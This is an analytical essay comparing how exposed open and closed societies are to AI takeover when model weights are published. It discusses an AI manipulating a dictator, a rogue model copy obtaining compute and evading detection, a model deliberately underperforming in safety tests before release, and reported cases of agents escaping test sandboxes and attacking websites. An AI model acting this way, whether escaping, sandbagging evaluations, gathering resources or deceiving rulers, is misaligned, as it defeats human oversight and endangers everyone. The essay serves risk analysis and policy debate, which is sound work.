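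The choice of which defenders get access also affects which countries benefit. Anthropic's rules exclude Chinese and Russian companies. People in China benefit from patches to the American software they use, but makers of Chinese routers and phones have to find flaws in their products with weaker models. When a comparable open-weight model arrives, attackers can use it against both American and Chinese products, and the Chinese ones will be less prepared, so an American company's decision to withhold a model could leave a closed regime more exposed than an open society.

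## Whether open weights expose open societies to AI takeover

A head start gives people time to prepare for human attackers. It may also help against takeover by a misaligned AI, but then the danger comes from the AI system itself, and the people who released or ran it could lose as much as anyone else. No such takeover has happened, so comparisons of open societies with closed regimes have to be based on how each distributes power and on a few far smaller incidents.

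### Why a dictator may be easier to capture

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks an AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that an AI that had learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In a dictatorship it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

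Harari's 2024 book *Nexus* calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". A dictator can't read every report himself, so he depends on subordinates to choose what reaches him. Harari notes that these subordinates have usually been the biggest threat to autocrats. If a dictator replaces them with an AI that seems more loyal, the AI decides what he knows about his generals and rivals, and it could persuade him to arrest anyone who might stop it. SuperSummary's guide to the book points out that the fear of punishment that keeps human officials in line doesn't work on software.

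In a passage that Newwz Space reposted, Harari writes that the easiest way for an AI to seize power is to win the trust of "some paranoid Tiberius" rather than break out of a laboratory. The emperor Tiberius spent his last years on Capri, where Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of what he heard. But Tiberius eventually had Sejanus executed. A paranoid ruler may be easy to manipulate, but he may also come to suspect his adviser.

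Harari sees democracies as decentralised networks in which the branches of government, the press and universities check one another, according to *Nexus*, a review of his book on barcelona.cat. This works only if the institutions don't all depend on the same source of advice. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional future in which AI systems from two companies draft most proposals for a powerful American council, evaluate the options and filter what other members see. In that story the companies' executives benefit, but a misaligned AI in the same position could mislead the whole council at once. Courts and newspapers that ran different open-weight models on their own machines would be harder to mislead all at once, unless those models were all derived from the same one.

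Harari thinks AI endangers democracies too. He argues that democracy is a conversation and collapses if most of the voices belong to bots. He wants governments to ban bots that pose as people, but this would be hard to enforce against someone running a model privately. He also considers it extremely unlikely that a single computer will take over the world, and is more afraid of surveillance states that run on AI. So his argument is about which kind of state an AI could capture more easily, and it doesn't imply that either is likely to fall.

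The risk of an AI adviser gaining control of a dictator has little to do with open weights, because the adviser could run on a hosted model or one that the dictator's own government had built. Open societies would suffer too if the dictator had nuclear weapons.

### The reply from open weights

An AI might be able to gain power without persuading any ruler. It could copy itself to many computers, earn or steal money, and break into important systems until nobody could shut it down. People who think open societies are more exposed can point to the many copies of open-weight models that run there unmonitored. Nobody can recall these copies, as Özcan and colleagues stress, and some users will remove a model's safeguards or change its goals, perhaps by accident. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations.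 On this view, a takeover requires only one altered copy to succeed, and one may do so if there are enough of them.

Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of taking over, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 10% with 100,000 copies and 63% with a million. These hypothetical numbers illustrate why the reply seems strong.

The copies are not independent, though, because they share the same weights and so the same limitations. Let *c* be the chance that the model is capable of a takeover at all, *p* the chance that a single copy then succeeds, and *N* the number of copies. The total risk is

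R = c × (1 − (1 − p)^N).

The risk of takeover can't exceed *c*, the chance that the model is capable enough, however many copies there are. If *c* is 1%, a million copies can't raise the risk above 1%. Fine-tuning might make some copies more capable than others, which would weaken this limit, but the extra training takes skill and computing power.

The important difference between open-weight and hosted models is that strangers can alter open weights and run them where the developer can't monitor them. The number of copies doesn't distinguish the two, because a popular hosted model also runs as a very large number of simultaneous instances.

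### Would a copy be capable enough?

Today's open-weight models are probably not capable enough to take over. When UK AISI and CAISI told Kimi K3 to attack a small simulated network and gave it a way in, it completed the attack in only one of ten attempts. To take over, a model would have to choose its own targets, keep its computing power and survive attempts to remove it, probably for months.

The capability lag also means that the first model capable of a takeover will probably be hosted. If that model is misaligned, the danger will begin in its developer's data centre, perhaps months before any open-weight model reaches the same level. If it is aligned, defenders will be able to use it by the time a comparable open-weight model appears.

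That protection would fail if a developer published a model without realising what it could do. A comment on a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes a scenario in which a powerful model deliberately underperforms in its developer's safety tests, the developer publishes it, and it then spreads by itself. The commenter thinks a dangerous model could fairly easily hide its abilities in current tests. The scenario could begin in any country whose companies publish weights, and today that is mainly China.

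### Could it get computing power?

Running a thousand private copies of Kimi K3 on rented accelerators for a year would cost about $525 million, at about $60 an hour per copy. Each copy can serve several agents at once, so an AI might start with far fewer copies, but it would still need a steady supply of money.

The AI could try to earn or steal the money. Stolen keys to AI services wouldn't be enough, because they usually give access to a model that somebody else is running. To run its own weights, the AI would need to rent or break into suitable machines, and a dozen idle H200s are harder to find than a poorly protected office computer. The owner of a large data centre would also probably notice that its most expensive chips were busy. A smaller model could run on ordinary computers but would be less capable.

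An open society may be more exposed to AI takeover because accelerators are easier to rent anonymously in the United States than in China. But an AI could use a stolen identity or rent in another country, so the difference is probably small.

An AI might not need to steal or rent hardware if someone was willing to give it some. That person might agree with the AI's goals or believe he could control it. A rich company or a government could provide far more computing power than a hobbyist, so the helper might well be in a closed regime.

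### Would defenders detect it?

A rogue copy of an open-weight model may leave no trace while it runs quietly on someone's own machine, but to gain power it has to break into systems, move money or influence people, and each of these gives somebody a chance to notice. Defenders with early access to the strongest hosted models may also have better AI than the rogue copy.

That advantage may not last long. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning as an admission that nobody can now limit strong hacking ability to well-meaning users. Where patching is slow, a rogue copy of a model could also exploit flaws that defenders' better models had already found.

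There is little public evidence on how quickly anyone would detect a rogue copy. Detection alone would not stop it, because defenders would still have to find each machine running it, and the AI or a sympathiser could download the weights again.

Closed regimes may be better at shutting down data centres and networks. The Chinese government can order a data centre to close without waiting for a court, and it cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in 2009. But officials in a closed regime may hide an accident from the public and from each other. The Soviet government did not publicly admit the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 until monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. People in an open society are more likely to hear of a rogue AI from a journalist or the company responsible, so more people may be able to respond before it spreads.

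### Does it matter where it starts?

An altered copy of an open-weight model spreading from a rented server in Frankfurt could look for vulnerable computers in Shanghai as well as in Chicago. China's national firewall doesn't protect every Chinese company that has a server connected to the internet. A copy that started in Shenzhen could also attack targets abroad, as human hackers in China already do.

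So even if open societies host more unmonitored copies, their people don't necessarily face more of the resulting risk. It also isn't clear that open societies host more, since people in China can run the same models privately.

The country where a takeover began would matter more if the AI stayed local at first, for example by gaining control of one government or one country's electricity grid before it could threaten others. The outcome would then depend on how well that country detected intrusions and distributed political power, so Harari's argument applies best to this case. Location might matter less later, because if an AI gained enough military or economic power to dominate one major country, the others would have to deal with it too.

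### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The worry that a single copy might be enough resembles an argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or only moderately harmful, but the urn may contain a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might ban the research, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and eventually enough people would use such bombs to destroy many cities.

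Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing attacks, and they can't reliably solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. There are also always a few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question.

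Open weights would be an instance of Bostrom's "easy nukes" case if three things were true:

1. A published model let a small group cause devastation with equipment it could get.
2. At least one group with the equipment wanted to do so.
3. Defenders could not build adequate protection in time.

No published model is known to meet the first condition, although models may come closest in biology. The second condition might not be necessary if a model is misaligned. In Bostrom's example, a person has to want the destruction, but a model with harmful goals could act on them even if everyone who downloaded it meant well. That would be more like another of his categories, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and its users cause a disaster by accident. One example would be a developer publishing a misaligned model that had passed every safety test.

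Bostrom also explains why partial control may achieve little. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a disaster would require one such person, a thousand or a million, so he spreads the uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six. If the same reasoning holds for model weights, a government that removed half the copies in its territory would reduce the risk by much less than half.

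His more general remedy is preventive policing together with stronger global governance. To show how far the policing might go, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. A closed regime could introduce such a system more easily than an open society. But if one person anywhere in the world could cause the disaster, every country would need the system, because good policing in China doesn't protect China from someone in Brazil.

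Such a system could also increase the danger Harari describes. A surveillance network that watches everyone and reports to one ruler would be extremely useful to an AI that had gained control of him. Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about the disadvantages of his remedies because he thinks they are already well known. But this disadvantage is serious enough that a closed regime's greater power to watch its citizens can't simply count as protection against AI takeover.

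### Broad access as a protection

Keeping AI in few hands is also dangerous. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company might use advanced AI to seize power. At present even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that replaced them might be loyal to one person, openly or in secret. A few people might also be the only ones with access to AI much better than any other at hacking, weapons design and strategy. Forethought thinks this could happen in democracies as well as autocracies, though only with AI far more capable than today's.

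A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. Forethought warns that if the plotters relied on AI systems that were hiding their real goals, the coup might succeed only until the systems took power themselves. Even an open society with no open-weight models could be vulnerable to this if one company or office controlled the most capable AI.

Forethought recommends that developers share AI capabilities with several independent groups. 80,000 Hours wants wide access to the best AI when that is safe, and access for trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors when it isn't. Neither proposal requires anyone to publish weights. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that concentrated control could reduce misuse and the pressure on companies to neglect safety to win a race, but it considers the overall effect on other AI risks unclear.

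Publishing weights goes further than sharing them with trusted bodies, because nobody can later take the access away. Econlib's 2023 reply to Harari, *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the risk is much lower if individuals, companies and decentralised governments can all share AI. That fits Harari's view that distributed power is harder to capture. But people who have the weights may still lack the computing power to oppose someone who owns large data centres. And if AI began to speed up its own development, a capability lag of a few months could become an enormous difference, so open weights might offer little protection against a coup when people most needed it.

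In an August article in The Jakarta Post (2025), the political scientist Ian Bremmer expects both very closed and very open societies to become more fragile as AI spreads. His earlier "J-curve" held that firmly closed and fully open countries are both more stable than those in between. Later, if a few governments and companies control the best models, AI might strengthen autocracies and weaken democracies. He thinks the world can avoid this only if decentralised open-source models prevail. The same article, published in Nepali Times as *Can democracy survive AI?*, includes his example of Taiwanese activists building on DeepSeek. He notes the paradox that the model comes from an authoritarian country, and that success could also make it easier for malicious people to do harm.

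Bremmer writes about political stability, not about an AI taking power for itself, and he offers a broad forecast without data. His article is still a useful objection to the assumption that AI must strengthen closed societies if it weakens open ones.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, tries to weigh the benefits of open weights for AI safety against the danger of biological weapons. He considers models that could significantly help amateurs make such weapons, and estimates that releasing them with open weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than hosting similar models behind good safeguards. In most years hardly anyone would die, but a small chance of a pandemic that killed millions raises the average.

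Greenblatt bases this estimate on COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He guesses that such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total must also allow for a higher probability or worse pandemics. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many fairly competent people would attempt an attack.

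Even so, Greenblatt thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh these deaths. Researchers outside AI companies can fine-tune an open-weight model however they like, study a version that doesn't refuse requests, and examine its internals. He believes this research, along with greater public awareness of what AI can do, reduces the risk of AI takeover. He puts that risk at about 30%, and expects AI to kill about 20% of people on average, through takeover and other causes.

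Twenty percent of a world population of about eight billion is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open release that reduced this toll by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset the biological deaths. An increase of the same size would cause another 100,000 deaths. Whether release is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on whether it makes takeover more or less likely, and Greenblatt doesn't fully defend his view that release makes takeover less likely.

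One commenter on Greenblatt's post disputes the benefit to safety research, reporting that safety researchers had hardly used the full DeepSeek R1 and V3 and worked instead with smaller models of 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could publish small models and keep the largest ones hosted without losing much of the benefit. Another commenter replies that researchers do use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and will probably move to larger ones. Greenblatt concedes that open weights would matter much less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to hosted models.

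He doesn't campaign for these releases, and he calls the harm from them "a large tax in blood". But he thinks people who worry mainly about takeover should not campaign against them. He expects his view to change once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and adapt without help.

The risks and benefits in Greenblatt's estimate apply to both open and closed societies. A pandemic or a global takeover would hurt people in both, and researchers in both can use published weights to study the danger. His post is therefore better evidence on whether open weights are good for the world than on whether democracies are uniquely at risk from them.

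### Where agents have acted without authorisation

By summer 2026, AI agents had already acted outside their instructions, though on a much smaller scale than a takeover. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites (Ding and Anderson). Moon (2026) reports in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* that the American incidents involved unreleased models or reduced safeguards. Most of the agents that broke into outside systems ran on hosted American models.

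Kimi K3 went less far. In August the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Moon reports that a misconfigured environment let the model reach the internet, and Ding and Anderson add that it did not try to breach other companies' websites. According to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, Frontier Security warned that other models could probably escape the same way and that hostile users could exploit Kimi K3 because its weights are public.

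In the known cases, loss of control began while companies and researchers were developing or testing capable models. They had given the models tools and difficult tasks, and their precautions failed. Most of these companies are in an open society, but publishing weights didn't cause these failures. The United States would have faced much the same danger from its own companies' hosted models if nobody had released an open-weight model.

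These incidents don't show that open-weight models are easier to control. Kimi K3 may have done less because it is weaker at hacking than the leading American models. American companies also published accounts of their failures, while someone running an altered model at home may not notice a similar incident, or may keep quiet about it. A Chinese developer might tell only the government. The American companies could also stop running their models afterwards, which Moonshot could not do for copies of Kimi K3 on other people's machines.

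### More exposed, less exposed or about the same

The case that open weights expose open societies to AI takeover more than closed ones is weak. Renting computing power anonymously may be easier in an open society, and a closed regime may be able to shut down networks faster. But closed regimes also contain many private copies of open-weight models, and a rogue copy that starts in an open society can attack a closed one. Anyone defending the claim that open societies are more exposed would have to show that a closed regime could find rogue copies at home and keep out those that spread from abroad.

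The case that open societies are less exposed is stronger if the AI has to work through a government. Courts, elected legislatures and a free press can resist a captured leader, as long as they don't depend on the same AI. This advantage comes from dividing power among institutions, and open weights may strengthen it a little by letting each institution run its own model. This division of power would help much less against an AI that gained power by breaking into computers, or one that had already captured a nuclear-armed dictatorship.

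Open and closed societies seem about equally exposed to a takeover that begins with a released model. The same weights are available in both, and networks connect them, so where the model escapes would probably have little effect on who suffers. No takeover has happened that could test this judgement, and it is less certain for an AI that stays within one country, where the quality of that country's institutions could decide the outcome.
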